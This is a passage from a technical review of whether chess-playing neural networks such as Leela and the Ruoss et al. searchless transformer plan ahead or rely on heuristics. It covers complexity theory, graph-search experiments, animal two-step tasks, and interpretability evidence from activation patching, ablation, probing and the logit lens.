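The game looks much harder with several scores in play. Each player changes one score per turn, and whoever brings the last one to zero wins. The number of possible positions grows exponentially with the number of scores, but a formula still suffices. The player writes the remainders in binary and adds them without carrying, which gives the *nim-sum*. If the nim-sum is zero, every move loses against perfect play. For example, scores of 5, 6, 7 and 8 have remainders of 1, 2, 3 and 0, and their nim-sum is zero. If the 8 is replaced by a 10, the nim-sum is 2, and subtracting 2 from the 10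 is a winning move because it returns the nim-sum to zero.

A large number of possible continuations does not show that a problem requires search. Fraenkel (2006) observed that nim, a game of taking counters from piles, has a very easy winning strategy even though a moderately sized game can have more possible moves than chess. He thought chess was rather unlikely to have such an easy strategy, notably because of a theorem about chess on larger boards.

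### What the hardness of chess proves

According to the survey *Playing Games with Algorithms*, Fraenkel and Lichtenstein published a proof in 1981 that chess on an n × n board is EXPTIME-complete. Each side has one king, and its numbers of pawns, bishops, rooks and queens increase with the size of the board. The problem is to determine who can force checkmate from any given position. EXPTIME-completeness implies that any algorithm that always answers correctly will need time that grows faster than any power of n for some positions.

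The theorem describes how the number of steps grows with the size of the board, but people play chess on one size of board. It therefore doesn't rule out a simple rule that handles chess tactics, or show that a network that succeeds at them must be searching. An algorithm that takes 2^(n/10) steps is exponential, yet it needs fewer than two steps when n is 8. An algorithm that takes n^100 steps is polynomial but would need about 2 × 10^90 steps for the same board. The theorem also doesn't rule out Shannon's dictionary, which nobody can build but which would answer any position on the ordinary board with a single lookup, because the number of positions is finite.

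The result also depends on the draw rule. *Go under Chinese Rules with a Succinct Game History* (2026) notes that chess is PSPACE-complete, not EXPTIME-complete, when a game is drawn after a number of moves that grows polynomially with the size of the board. Nobody has proved that PSPACE-complete problems require exponential time. Real chess has a fifty-move draw rule, so this weaker result arguably fits it better.

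Even if the theorem did carry over to the ordinary board, it would not favour search over heuristics, because it applies to every algorithm, including every search. A search that stops after a fixed number of plies takes only polynomial time, so it too must get some positions wrong on large boards. Passing a trap test also doesn't require perfect play. A set of rules can solve 95% of the puzzles in a test and still be wrong about countless other positions. Fraenkel's judgement that chess probably has no easy winning strategy is reasonable, but a network doesn't need such a strategy to pass a trap test.

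### A searched value, learned by a network

Ruoss and colleagues came close to building the copy described above. They took positions from 10 million online games and had Stockfish search each legal move for 50 milliseconds, which took about 8,864 days of computing. This gave them 15.3 billion values of Q(s,a), each an estimate of the chance of winning after that move. They sorted the values into 128 equal ranges and trained the network to predict the right range from the position and the move.

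As with Jones, much of the calculation happened outside the network, when Stockfish scored positions for it. Unlike a table, the network has to estimate values for positions that Stockfish never scored. The researchers compared it with several other players in a tournament and on the same 10,000 puzzles, where a player had to find every move of the solution.

| Player | External search | Puzzles solved | Tournament rating |
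|---|---|---|---|
| Network of Ruoss and colleagues | None | 95.4% | 2299 |
| AlphaZero, value network | None | 82.0% | 1992 |
| AlphaZero | 400 MCTS simulations | 95.6% | 2470 |
| Leela, value network | None | 95.9% | 2418 |
| Leela | 400 MCTS simulations | 99.6% | 2858 |
| Stockfish 16 | 50 ms per move | 99.8% | 2711 |

AlphaZero, the chess program Leela was modeled on, solved only about 20 more puzzles out of 10,000 with its search than the new network did without any. Leela's value network, also without external search, did slightly better than both. A tester who saw only the puzzle scores could not have told which of the three was running a search.

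None of this shows that the network plays by heuristics alone. Ruoss and colleagues noted that a transformer might learn to carry out the repeated steps of a search across its layers. They tested the effect of depth by training smaller networks with different numbers of layers but the same number of parameters. Puzzle accuracy was 55% with 2 layers, 41% with 4, 80% with 8, 81% with 16 and 80% with 32. Eight layers clearly beat two, as we would expect if the network searched internally. But extra layers can also help a network combine features of the current position, so the result fits either explanation.

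The network's occasional failure to finish won games is just as ambiguous, because it could come from a lack of planning or from the training scores. When several moves all win easily, the network gives them the same top score. It may begin one winning plan, switch to another on the next move and sometimes fail to win. In the training data, all of Stockfish's forced mates had a value of 100%, whether they took three moves or five, so a search using the same scores would not favour the faster mate either.

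### Removing the shortcuts from training

In chess, nobody can list all the heuristics that a network might have learned. In *Transformers Struggle to Learn to Search*, Saparov, Pawar and colleagues (2025) used a simpler problem and controlled every example. The network receives a list of one-way connections between points, a starting point and a goal, and has to name the next point on a route to the goal. A wrong turn may look no worse than the right one until several steps later.

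They measured difficulty by the number of steps a solver has to look ahead:

L = min{ |P|, max |Sᵢ| }

Here |P| is the length of the route to the goal and the |Sᵢ| are the lengths of the other paths from the start. A solver can stop when it reaches the goal or when every other path has run out, whichever takes fewer steps.

At L = 1, two rules are enough: go to the goal if it is next to the start, and otherwise choose the neighbour that is not a dead end. The researchers first generated graphs in a simple random way, which they called *naive*. Nearly all of these had an L of 1 or 2, and larger values were exponentially rarer. They also built a *balanced* set, with every L up to 20 equally common, and designed it to make known shortcuts useless. They then trained small six-layer transformers of the same design on 883 million examples from one set or the other, and trained a third network only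 on balanced graphs with L up to 12.

| Training graphs | Score on new naive graphs | L = 4 | L = 5 | L = 14 | L = 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Naive | 99% | 93% | 26% | 51% | 49% |
| Balanced, L up to 20 | 99% | 100% | 100% | 99% | 97% |
| Balanced, L up to 12 | 99% | 100% | 100% | 96% | 49% |

*Accuracy on graphs absent from training; the last four columns use balanced graphs*

All three networks scored 99% on new naive graphs, so such a test could not distinguish them. These graphs were of the same kind as the examples the first network had learned its methods from. The difference appeared only when the researchers tested greater depths on graphs designed to block shortcuts.

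The low score at L = 5 does not prove that the first network had learned no search at all. Saparov and colleagues changed individual steps of the networks' computation and traced the effects on the answer. They found that the networks trained on balanced graphs build, for each point, a set of the points reachable from it. Each layer merges sets, so the distance covered can double from one layer to the next. They identified this method in 92–99% of the examples they examined for the network trained on all depths, but in no more than 5% for an untrained network.

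They also identified it in 88% of the L = 5 examples for the network trained on naive graphs, even though that network got only 26% of such problems right. The network merged sets inefficiently, with only 23% of its merges at that depth joining the largest sets available, compared with 73% in the network trained on all depths. Its low score may therefore reflect a poor search rather than a pure shortcut, though the researchers allow that networks may use other methods alongside this one.

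### Habits that look like plans

Psychologists and neuroscientists faced the same problem when studying people and animals. In the *two-step task*, a subject first chooses left or right. In a typical version, left leads to a green screen 70% of the time and a yellow one otherwise, and right does the reverse. On either screen, the subject chooses again and may receive a reward. According to *When Does Model-Based Control Pay Off?* (2016), the chances of reward drift slowly between 25% and 75%, so the subject has to keep learning.

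Suppose a subject chooses left, which rarely leads to yellow, but lands on yellow and wins a reward. A subject who simply repeats rewarded actions will tend to choose left again, while one who thinks about where each choice leads will tend to choose right, because right usually leads to yellow. Researchers therefore took switching after a rewarded rare transition as a sign of planning, which in this task means using a model of what follows each choice.

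Akam, Costa and Dayan (2015), in *Simple Plans or Sophisticated Habits?*, showed through simulation that strategies without a model of where choices lead can, under certain conditions, look like planning. Small, seemingly harmless changes to the task can help create this resemblance. One such strategy is the habit "if rewards have lately come on yellow, choose right". As long as right usually leads to yellow, this habit produces the same switch as planning, but the subject need not represent where either choice leads.

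*The Anterior Cingulate Cortex Predicts Future States to Mediate Model-Based Action Selection* (2021) describes a version designed to prevent this. The experimenters occasionally reverse the transitions, so that left becomes the usual way to yellow. The table shows what each kind of subject tends to do after choosing left and winning on yellow, assuming the planner has noticed the reversal.

| Subject | Right usually leads to yellow | Left usually leads to yellow |
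|---|---|---|
| Repeats rewarded actions | Left | Left |
| Plans with the current transitions | Right | Left |
| Follows the habit for yellow | Right | Right |

Both columns are needed to tell the three subjects apart. The subject that plans makes the same choice as the subject acting from habit before the reversal, and the same choice as the simplest learner after it.

Failure is hard to interpret here too. *When Does Model-Based Control Pay Off?* reports simulations in which planning earned no more reward than simpler learning in the original task, so even a subject who could plan well would have had little reason to make the effort.

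### Raising the cost of mimicry

Testers can make mimicry harder but not impossible. The simplest way is to draw fresh positions after training has ended. A lookup table can then score 95% only if it covers about 95% of the positions the tester might draw, which would take around 5 × 10^43 bits for the whole of chess. Fresh positions are much less effective against general rules, as Scoring and the naive graphs show.

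A heuristic is less likely to pass a trap test if the tester changes the rules of the game. Suppose pawns may no longer capture queens. The queen can now take the knight safely, so a player who works out the replies under the new rule plays A, while one who follows the old heuristic about defended pieces still plays B. But this test works only if the player can be told the new rule, and a network trained on ordinary chess usually has no input for that. Even if it looks ahead, its look-ahead will still include pawns capturing queens. Saparov and colleagues' graphs avoid this difficulty because every problem comes with its own list of connections, which amounts to a new set of legal moves.

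Changing the goal has a similar effect. A table of searched values works for only one goal, so for 100 goals the 6-kilobyte table grows to about 600 kilobytes. A search can keep its procedure and replace the evaluator, but some heuristics adapt as easily. If the tester makes a queen worth 1 point, giving it up for a knight gains 2 points and A becomes the better move. A rule that compares the current values of the two pieces allows the capture, while a fixed rule against giving a queen for a knight does not.

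The most demanding traps are of a kind not seen in training. The network trained on graphs with L up to 12 got 99% right at L = 13 and 96% at L = 14, which is hard to explain by patterns learned separately for each depth. At L = 19 its accuracy fell to 50%, but Saparov and colleagues still identified the set-merging method in 84% of the examples they examined.

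## What did behavioural and internal tests find in the same chess network?

The neural network inside Leela Chess Zero is a good case for comparing behavioural and internal evidence, because people have tested both its moves on hard problems and its activations. Jenner and colleagues found signs of look-ahead inside the network. A commenter on their work then gave the network composed chess problems and concluded from its answers that calculation contributes little to its strength. In both cases the network ran without the engine's external search, so it chose each move in a single pass through its layers.

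The version of Leela's network that Jenner and colleagues studied is a transformer with 15 layers and 109 million parameters. It keeps a separate set of activations for each of the 64 squares, and components called attention heads carry information between squares. The network scores each move using only the final activations on the square the piece leaves and the square it lands on, the *target square*. A separate value output estimates the chances of a win, a draw and a loss, and shares nearly all of the network's computation with the move scores. The training data came from MCTS by an earlier network, so Leela's network, like that of Ruoss and colleagues, learned from the results of another system's search.

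### Choosing puzzles and a place to look

Jenner and colleagues needed positions where Leela was likely to look ahead and where they knew which future moves to look for. They filtered puzzles using Leela and a weaker network with only 390,000 parameters. They dropped a puzzle if the weaker network gave more than a 10% probability to any of the solver's moves, or if Leela gave less than 50% to any of them. They also required the weaker network to give at least 50% to the opponent's reply, so that the reply was fairly obvious and there was only one continuation to look for. These filters left the roughly 22,500 puzzles mentioned earlier.

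In one of them, White moves a knight to g6, and Black's only reply is to take it with a pawn. White then moves a rook to h4, giving checkmate. Since the network scores immediate moves from the squares they involve, Jenner and colleagues guessed that it might also store information about future moves on the squares those moves involve. In this puzzle, they therefore looked at h4, where the third move lands.

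### Patching the square of a future move

*Activation patching* tests whether a network's output depends on the information in a particular part of the network. The experimenters run the network on the original puzzle and on a "corrupted" copy with a small change, such as an extra pawn. They then run the original again, but replace the activations for one square in one layer with those from the corrupted copy. If the right move becomes much less likely, the original activations held information the network needed.

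The choice of corruption matters because even a crude rule about unsafe squares would detect an extra pawn that simply attacked g6. Jenner and colleagues therefore generated a few hundred small changes per puzzle and kept those that cut Leela's probability for the right move to below 10% but hardly lowered the weaker network's. The corrupted board thus differs in a way that matters to the tactic but that the weaker network doesn't detect.

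They measured the effect in log-odds. If the network gives the right move a probability p, its log-odds are

ln( p / (1 − p) )

Log-odds are 0 when the probability is 50%. In layer 10, patching the third move's target square lowered the log-odds by 1.88 on average, enough to reduce a probability of 50% to 13%. The largest effect from any other square in each puzzle, excluding the corrupted square and the first move's target square, averaged 0.55, which would reduce 50% to about 37%. This comparison favours the other squares because it uses the largest effect among 61 squares in each puzzle, but the third move's target square still had more than three times the effect.

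The corrupted square mattered most in the early layers, the third move's target square became important in the middle layers, and the first move's target square mattered most in the late layers. We would expect this order if the network first computes something about the rook on h4 and then uses it to score the knight's move to g6. The second move's target square did not stand out in the same way, and Jenner and colleagues could not establish why.

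### Cutting a connection and reading out a move

*Ablation* removes part of the computation instead of replacing it. When Jenner and colleagues patched attention heads one at a time, L12H12 (head 12 in layer 12) had by far the largest average effect. An attention head has 4,096 weights, one for every pair of squares, that set how much information one square receives from the other. In L12H12, they zeroed only the weight that lets the first move's target square receive information from the third move's target square. In more than 10% of the puzzles, this lowered the log-odds of the right move by more than 1.5, enough to reduce a probability of 50% to 18%. Zeroing the other 4,095 weights together had a much smaller effect.

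Removing one of about 1.5 million attention weights could stop the network from picking the right move, but it did so only in a minority of puzzles. L12H12 is probably not the only part of the network that carries such information.

Other heads seem to help work out what a piece could do after a future move. Jenner and colleagues identified 78 heads, out of 360, whose attention follows the moves of a knight, bishop or rook. In the example, blocking the rook heads from carrying information out of h4 should hide the fact that a rook there gives mate. They ran this test on puzzles with more than three moves, so that the third move still had consequences to work out. The log-odds fell by at least 1.5 in 60% of these puzzles. Blocking heads for the wrong type of piece, or blocking a random square, had little effect.

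The third method, *probing*, tests whether a simple classifier can read the future move from the activations. Jenner and colleagues trained a probe on 70% of the puzzles and tested it on the rest. Given the first move's target square, it identified the third move's target square with 92% accuracy after layer 12. The same kind of probe reached only 15% accuracy on a network with random weights, so the probe itself was not solving the puzzles.

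A successful probe shows that information is present, but not that the network uses it. Patching and ablation show that the network uses something on a square, but not what it is. In *Erik Jenner on Learned Look-Ahead*, an interview with Filan, Jenner said he would have worried about any claim about the network's mechanism if he'd had only the probe. The three results support one another because they all involve the same square.

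### How far the internal evidence goes

Jenner and colleagues followed a single line of play in each puzzle and did not describe the full algorithm. Jenner told Filan that the results fit at least two procedures. The network might start from a checkmate it could give later and look for a move that sets it up, or it might take each possible first move and evaluate the follow-ups. Only the second resembles search as defined earlier. *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* (2025), a study of planning in networks that play the box-pushing game Sokoban, also says the chess work covers particular mechanisms rather than the whole learned algorithm.

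The puzzles were also unusual. In 83% of them, compared with 47% before filtering, the first two moves landed on the same square, usually because the solver sacrificed a piece and the opponent took it. The effects were generally much weaker in puzzles where the squares differed. For L12H12 the result reversed, and zeroing the single weight had less effect than zeroing all the others.

Some puzzles showed no effect. Jenner thought he could explain many of these individually, but conceded in an interview with Filan that his explanations might not convince readers. In the post that introduced the paper, Jenner wrote that the mechanisms seemed much less common in random positions, and that much of Leela's strength comes from good decisions in ordinary ones. He guessed in the interview that some look-ahead always runs but often has little influence because heuristics have already determined the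 move, though the experiments did not test this.

### Longer lines and alternative moves

Cruz asked whether the same methods would find moves further ahead. He grouped puzzles by the squares on which successive moves land. In a "112" puzzle, such as the knight sacrifice, the first two moves land on one square and the third on another. In an "11223" puzzle, the first two moves land on one square, the next two on a second, and the fifth on a third.

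Patching the fifth move's square had a strong effect in 11223 puzzles but hardly any in 11233 puzzles. In the 11233 puzzles, the solver's fifth move captures the piece the opponent has just moved, so the fourth and fifth moves land on the same square.

L12H12 followed a similar rule. It tended to carry information back when two moves landed on the same square and the next landed elsewhere, whether these were moves 1 to 3 or moves 3 to 5. This suggests that the network reuses the same mechanism at different depths.

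The evidence for the seventh move is much weaker than for the fifth, so "up to seven moves ahead" is a tentative upper figure. Patching the seventh move's square had a small effect in most groups, and a probe for the move did only slightly better than the same kind of probe on a random network. Cruz had few long puzzles, so he relaxed the filter to collect about 2,200. The relaxed filter allowed puzzles where the weaker network gave the right first move a probability of up to 20%, and it no longer required the opponent's second move to be obvious. More of these puzzles may therefore have been solvable without look-ahead, which could have weakened the effect.

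Cruz also looked for signs that the network considers more than one line. He selected positions with two promising first moves, A and B, each of which Leela gave a probability of at least 30%. Each also needed a clear continuation, with separate squares for the first and third moves. Of about four million Lichess puzzles, 609 met his conditions, and the groups he plotted contained 36, 111, 49 and 71 puzzles. Patching the square of B's *third* move often made the network more likely to play A, and patching the square of A's third move often made it more likely to play B.

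This goes beyond a single line, since information about both continuations affects the choice. But the probabilities of all moves add up to 100%, so anything that lowers B's score makes A more likely. The result shows that B's score depends on something at the square of B's follow-up, but not that the network plays both lines forward and evaluates where they end. Cruz said that he could not tell planning from sophisticated pattern matching.

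Newer work is ambiguous in the same way. *Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer* (Lin, Jin and colleagues, 2026) breaks the computation of BT4, a later Leela network, into simpler features and traces which of them affect each move. The pathways for different candidate moves ran largely in parallel. A network that examines several lines would have such pathways, but so would one that matches a separate set of patterns to each move.

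### Recognising a tactic without playing it out

The commenter suggests instead that Leela recognises *multi-move patterns*. In the example, a network could learn that moving a knight to g6 is often right when the enemy king is on h8, another white piece covers g8, and a rook is ready to reach the h-file. At first it would sometimes play the move when the tactic fails. With more training it would learn the exceptions, such as a black bishop on d2 that can drop back to h6 and block the check, or a black knight on g2 that guards h4.

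Such a network would need information about h4, because the pattern works only if the rook can go there. Patching h4 would disrupt its choice of move just as it would disrupt a calculation, so the commenter argued that the methods cannot separate the two explanations even in principle. Any network that gets these positions right must contain the relevant information, and the disagreement is about how that information got there.

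Whether the objection holds depends on what the activations on h4 represent. If they represent the rook's move to h4 as part of a continuation, and the network uses this to choose the knight move, that is look-ahead as defined earlier. If they represent only that h4 is free and within the rook's reach, they encode the present board, and a rule that uses them is a heuristic. The probe's 92% accuracy does not distinguish between these cases, because the present board determines the third move in these puzzles. A feature that marks the key square of a familiar tactic could be enough for the probe to predict that move.

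The knight sacrifice also illustrates the spectrum that Jenner described in reply. A network could learn the sacrifice for exactly these squares, then for their mirror image, then for any capture on g6 when the pawn cannot safely leave the h-file, and so on towards a general procedure. Jenner thought the attention heads were evidence that the network uses the same mechanisms in many positions. The commenter agreed that a network may have general circuits for whether a piece can reach a square. But the commenter replied that the argument does not depend on a sharp boundary, only on the fact that some systems that clearly just recognise patterns would give the same experimental results.

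That reply is a strong answer to the evidence from patching a single square. It is less convincing against the results as a whole, because a large collection of separate patterns would not obviously send its information through the same few heads, or reuse L12H12 for later moves. But Lin and colleagues found features in BT4 that look much like stored tactics. One in an early layer responds to checks that force the loss of a rook or queen. Another responds to squares where the opponent's queen threatens mate. The first matched its description in 71.5% of the cases where it was active, but was active in only 11.6% of the cases that fit the description, so it may cover a narrower pattern. Features like these could be the patterns the commenter had in mind, or parts that a look-ahead procedure uses.

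### A test with composed problems

In September 2024 the commenter tried to tell the explanations apart by testing the network's behaviour. People compose chess problems so that the solution is hard to guess, and the positions often look unlike those in real games. A network that calculates should do better on these problems than one that relies on familiar patterns.

The commenter collected 193,704 problems from the website of Schwalbe, the German association for chess composition, then removed those with invented rules and checked the rest with Stockfish. In many of the remaining 54,424 problems, White wins easily with several moves and the difficulty lies in finding the fastest mate, which Leela's training does not reward. The commenter therefore kept only the 1,895 problems with a single winning move. Of these, 1,274 were forced mates in fewer than ten moves. (A mate "in two" means two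 moves by White, or three plies.)

Leela found the right first move in slightly over half of the problems. Random choice among 30 legal moves would find about 3%, so this is impressive, but the commenter's argument rests on three further results:

- Leela solved deeper mates *more* often than shallow ones, while people and search programs usually find deeper mates harder.
- In the mates it solved, its value output gave White a winning chance of about 40% on average, whatever the depth. In those it failed, the figure was about 30%.
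- When White was far behind in material, the predicted winning chance fell to around zero, even in problems where Leela had chosen the winning move.

The winning chances are the most interesting of the three. If the network had calculated that a move forces mate, its value output should indicate a nearly certain win. A searching program that is a rook down may start with a low score, but the score jumps once it finds the mate. Leela's value output showed no comparable jump.

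The premise is reasonable but not guaranteed. Jenner and colleagues found that their patching and ablation results also appeared in the value output, so on their puzzles information about the third move affected the predicted result. But Leela's policy and value outputs can disagree. Sandmann and colleagues examined puzzles where the network favours the correct move at an intermediate layer but ends up choosing another. They found that in 97.0% of cases the value output rated the position after the correct move above the position after the chosen one. However, the experimenters had already played each move on the board, so the network had one ply less to work out.

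An average of 40% also leaves room for some calculation. Suppose the network gives a 95% winning chance whenever it has worked out the win, and 30% whenever it has only guessed the move. If s is the share of solved mates that it worked out, then

0.95s + 0.30(1 − s) = 0.40

which gives s ≈ 0.15. On these invented assumptions, the network would have calculated about one solved mate in seven. The average cannot confirm that figure, since a slightly more favourable set of positions would also raise it from 30% to 40%. The commenter made a similar concession, saying that the results fit a mixture in which pattern recognition does most of the work and look-ahead occasionally helps.

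### Were the first moves lucky?

Jenner replied that the problems were probably so hard that Leela often found the first move partly by luck, meaning that the move looked natural for reasons unrelated to the mate. The low winning chances would then show that Leela had not understood these particular problems, but would be weak evidence about positions where it does look ahead.

The two tests did use very different positions and different standards of success:

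| | Jenner and colleagues | The commenter |
|---|---|---|
| Source | Puzzles from human games | Composed problems |
| Number of positions | About 22,500 | 1,895 |
| Weaker network had to fail | Yes | No |
| Leela had to succeed | Yes, on all of the solver's moves | No |
| Opponent's reply had to be obvious | Yes | No |
| What counted as success | All of the solver's moves | The first move |

Jenner's reply explains the low winning chances, but it also weakens the case for look-ahead. If Leela can find more than half of the winning first moves in difficult problems without understanding why they win, success on a trap is poor evidence of look-ahead unless the tester checks more than the first move. The reply also implies that the network's look-ahead, if it has any, often fails on unfamiliar positions. The commenter had considered removing problems that a weaker network could solve, but expected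 critics to say that this would select the problems least suited to such networks.

The result about depth is weaker than it looks. The commenter suggested that short mates have more surprising first moves, because the composer has fewer moves in which to create an effect. Depth and surprise then change together, and the result cannot show which of them matters. Here is an invented example in which greater depth makes every kind of problem harder:

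| | Natural first move | Surprising first move | Share with a surprising first move | Solved overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short mates | 80% | 40% | 80% | 48% |
| Long mates | 70% | 20% | 20% | 60% |

The network in this example solves more long mates overall, even though it does worse on long mates in both of the first two columns. To remove the confound, a tester would have to compare problems with equally surprising first moves, for instance by matching the probability a weaker network gives those moves.

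The deepest problems are also poor tests of a limited look-ahead. A mate in n takes 2n − 1 plies, so a mate in five takes nine, already beyond the seven moves in Cruz's tentative result. If Leela finds the first move of a mate in eight, it has almost certainly not followed the line to the end, and nobody in this exchange claimed that it had. The mates in two are more informative because they take only three plies. But composed problems may give Black several good defences, and a network that follows one line could miss the defence that matters.

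The commenter's broadest conclusion was that deliberate calculation could not account for a substantial part of Leela's success at solving puzzles or predicting results. Jenner thought it plausible that look-ahead contributes only a small part of Leela's strength, but rightly objected to ruling out a larger contribution on the basis of such specific problems. The test gives good reason to doubt that Leela has a general procedure for calculating mates in unfamiliar positions, but it doesn't show that the network fails to look ahead in the forcing, game-like puzzles where Jenner and colleagues found their effects.

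### Predictions that would separate the two readings

Several tests could distinguish stored multi-move patterns from look-ahead that works on new combinations. The first two below come from the commenter, and the others follow from Jenner's reply and the problem with depth.

| Test | Multi-move patterns predict | General look-ahead predicts |
|---|---|---|
| Remove one tactic from the data that teaches the network to predict mates, but keep it in the data that teaches moves | It plays the moves but does not predict the mate | It plays the moves and predicts the mate |
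| Add a defender that spoils a familiar tactic in a way absent from training | It still plays the tactic | It rejects the tactic |
| Patch the third move's square in composed problems that the network solves | Large effects do not go with high winning chances | Large effects go with high winning chances and correct later moves |
| Compare mates of different depths with equally surprising first moves | Depth matters little once familiarity is equal | Success falls as the mate approaches the limit of the look-ahead |

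Jenner predicted that his methods would find smaller effects in the composed problems, that Leela would be less confident there, and that it would often miss later moves after getting the first one right. Neither side reported results for these predictions in the exchange. If the predictions held, they would support Jenner's account of the low winning chances, but the commenter could accept most of them too, since a pattern-matcher should also be less confident on unfamiliar positions. The third test in the table better distinguishes the two accounts because it compares problems within the same set.

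The test with a removed tactic addresses the disagreement most directly, but it requires training a network on data the tester controls. The result would depend on how much the tester removes. Jenner expected a network to predict the mate correctly if the missing tactic was narrow, because the move and value outputs share so much computation. He was less sure about a broad category, such as all mates on the king's back rank. A network in the middle of his spectrum would pass the test if a narrow tactic was removed but fail if a broad category was removed.

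The commenter also proposed retraining Leela on helpmates, problems in which both sides cooperate to reach checkmate. If Leela has a general look-ahead procedure, it should learn this task more easily. Jenner agreed that Leela would probably learn it faster than a new network would, but expected most of the advantage to come from something closer to pattern recognition. Faster learning could fit either explanation, so speed alone would not distinguish between them.

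Tests on unusual positions have so far given mixed results. *Out-of-distribution Tests Reveal Compositionality in Chess Transformers* (2025) examined a different network, trained only to imitate moves. The network reliably followed the rules in positions very unlike its training data, but only partly adapted its strategy to Chess960, which shuffles the starting pieces, and to Horde, in which one side has a mass of pawns. Against people on Lichess, it played Chess960 nearly as well as standard chess. Following the rules in new positions shows that a network has learned more than a list of familiar boards, but a network can do this without looking ahead.

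Cruz ran a small test of this kind on Leela itself. He wanted puzzles of the "112" type in which two first moves each led to mate in two, but found none among the four million on Lichess, so he composed some by hand. Leela sometimes played neither mate, even when the puzzle was fairly simple. In one puzzle that Leela failed, L12H12 still attended mainly to the squares of the two mating lines, though only weakly. When he changed the position to discourage the rook moves that Leela had preferred, the network favoured the mates and the head attended to those squares much more strongly.

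## Can a network find the right move and still play the wrong one?

Leela's network sometimes favours the right move partway through its computation and then plays a different one. Sandmann and colleagues found thousands of puzzles in which this happens. Jenner and colleagues had studied the same network but excluded every puzzle it failed. In most of the failures that Sandmann and colleagues could test, they found the same signs of look-ahead that appear in solved puzzles.

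### Reading a move from each layer

Each layer of a transformer adds its output to a running set of activations. Leela normally computes its move probabilities from these activations only after the last of its 15 layers. The *logit lens*, which the blogger nostalgebraist introduced for language models in 2020, applies this output stage to the activations at an earlier point. The result is the move probabilities Leela would produce if the remaining layers added nothing.

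Leela needs a modified version of the lens because the network rescales its activations at every layer. Sandmann and colleagues set the contributions of the later layers to zero, kept the rescaling, and passed the activations of all 64 squares to the ordinary policy output. Some other versions of the lens train a decoder to match the network's final answer, which would tend to hide the disagreements between layers that Sandmann and colleagues wanted to study.

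A readout from an unfinished computation might be meaningless, so the readouts played chess against one another as a test. Their ratings rose from 351 before the first layer to 993 after layer 5, 1082 after layer 10 and 1670 after layer 13. The complete network, which ends with layer 14 (the numbering starts at 0), reached 2268. Most of the readouts are weak players, but their moves are far from random.

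The leading move often changes between layers. In one puzzle that the network solves with a knight sacrifice, the early layers favour greedy captures. The sacrifice leads after layer 6, but trails a queen check after layer 9 and a rook move after layer 12. In the final output, the sacrifice has a probability of 87.5%. A brief lead at one layer is therefore weak evidence that the network has worked anything out.

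### Forgotten puzzles

A *forgotten puzzle* is one whose solution is the network's top move at an intermediate layer but not in the final output. In one example, Black can force mate in two by capturing on f1 with the queen, but the network retreats the queen to c8.

| Readout | Queen takes on f1 | Queen retreats to c8 |
|---|---|---|
| After layer 0 | 45.7% | 0.02% |
| After layer 6 | 47.9% | 0.02% |
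| After layer 11 | 60.3% | 0.06% |
| After layer 12 | 88.3% | 0.07% |
| After layer 13 | 30.6% | 2.4% |
| Final output | 5.8% | 37.0% |

The capture is already the most probable move after layer 0, when the network can hardly have worked out a mate. Early readouts favour captures, and the winning move here is one. The rise to 88.3% after layer 12 is more interesting, because that layer contains L12H12, the attention head that carries information from the third move's target square to the first's. When Sandmann and colleagues cut that single connection, the final probability of the capture fell from 5.8% to 1.0%.

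The dataset contains 8,648 forgotten puzzles from Lichess, selected using filters modelled on those of Jenner and colleagues, and 23,601 solved ones for comparison. In 87.3% of the forgotten puzzles, the winning line involves a sacrifice, meaning the solver's material balance falls below its starting level at some point. In 45.6% the line ends in checkmate, and about half of those are mates in two. The correct first moves are mostly checks and captures, but in 68.3% of the puzzles the network plays a quiet move instead.

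In these traps, unlike those with the queen and the knight, the tempting move is cautious rather than greedy, and a player has to look ahead to see that giving up material wins.

### Is the look-ahead still working?

The right move might rank first at an intermediate layer by luck, or because a crude rule favours checks and captures. Sandmann and colleagues repeated the patching, ablation and probing experiments on the forgotten puzzles to test whether look-ahead contributes. The network still gives the right move some probability in its final output, so they could measure whether an intervention lowers that probability.

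Patching, ablation and probing all gave the same pattern as on solved puzzles. Patching the third move's target square had an unusually large effect in the middle and late layers. Cutting the connection in L12H12 lowered the log-odds of the right move by more than 1.5 in over 10% of the puzzles, and in 61.6% of them it had a larger effect than cutting the head's other 4,095 connections together. Probes identified the third move with up to 79% accuracy, compared with 90% on solved puzzles. Patching and ablation had somewhat smaller effects than on solved puzzles, which Sandmann and colleagues attribute to the right move starting with less probability to lose.

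They counted look-ahead as present in a puzzle if patching the third move's square did more damage than 95% of patches to random squares. By this standard, it was present in 85.9% of the 5,597 puzzles suitable for the test. But look-ahead can be present without being the reason the right move leads. To test whether it was the reason, they took 3,781 puzzles in which the right move still led after layer 13 and cut the connection in L12H12 and a similar one in another head, L13H3. The right move lost its lead in 32.2% of these puzzles, compared with 8.4% when they cut a different connection in each head.

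In total, the right move lost its lead in about 1,200 puzzles, or 14% of the forgotten ones, when look-ahead information was removed. The control suggests that some of these would have changed anyway. The method also misses cases, because the information can travel by other routes. The experiments support the claim that look-ahead often contributes to the intermediate answer, but they don't show that it produced the answer in all 8,648 puzzles.

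"Forgotten" can also suggest that the network had settled on the right move more firmly than it had. The median probability of the right move was 26.2% after layer 13 and 15.9% in the final output, so the network typically had a modest preference for the move, which then weakened. The mate on f1 is a more dramatic example than most.

### The winning chances

The value output is another check on how much the network has worked out. It favours the correct move in 97.0% of forgotten puzzles once each move has been made on the board. Before any move is made, however, it gives an average winning chance of only 21.6% in these puzzles, against 63.0% in solved ones. After the correct move, the average for forgotten puzzles rises to 75.6%.

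This complicates the argument from composed problems, in which the commenter took low winning chances as a sign that Leela had not calculated the mate. Forgotten puzzles combine low winning chances with evidence of look-ahead. Sandmann and colleagues explain this by the way the value output learns. It learns to predict the results of games, so its estimate should reflect the moves that the network is likely to play:

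V(s) ≈ Σ π(m) V(s, m)

Here π(m) is the probability that the policy gives to move m, and V(s, m) is the value of the position after that move. For the forgotten puzzles, the right-hand side gives a winning chance of 23.0%, close to the direct estimate of 21.6%. A low estimate makes sense if the network will probably not play the winning move.

The network's look-ahead may instead represent the winning line by layer 12 without establishing that it wins. The network would then have found only a promising continuation, not a proven mate, and its value output may be low for that reason. The agreement between the two averages does not rule this out.

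### Making the network less cautious

If the look-ahead often works, something later in the network must favour the wrong move. In 63.4% of the forgotten puzzles, the right move still leads after the last layer's attention step, so only the final feed-forward step, which processes each square separately, can have displaced it. Sandmann and colleagues suspected *safety priors*, learned tendencies towards safe play that usually help but go wrong in rare tactical positions.

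They first measured how much each layer's preferred moves change properties such as king safety. For this they used evaluation terms that programmers had written by hand for Stockfish 8, an older version of the engine. If c(s) is the value of a term in position s, and c(s, m) its value after move m, the average change is

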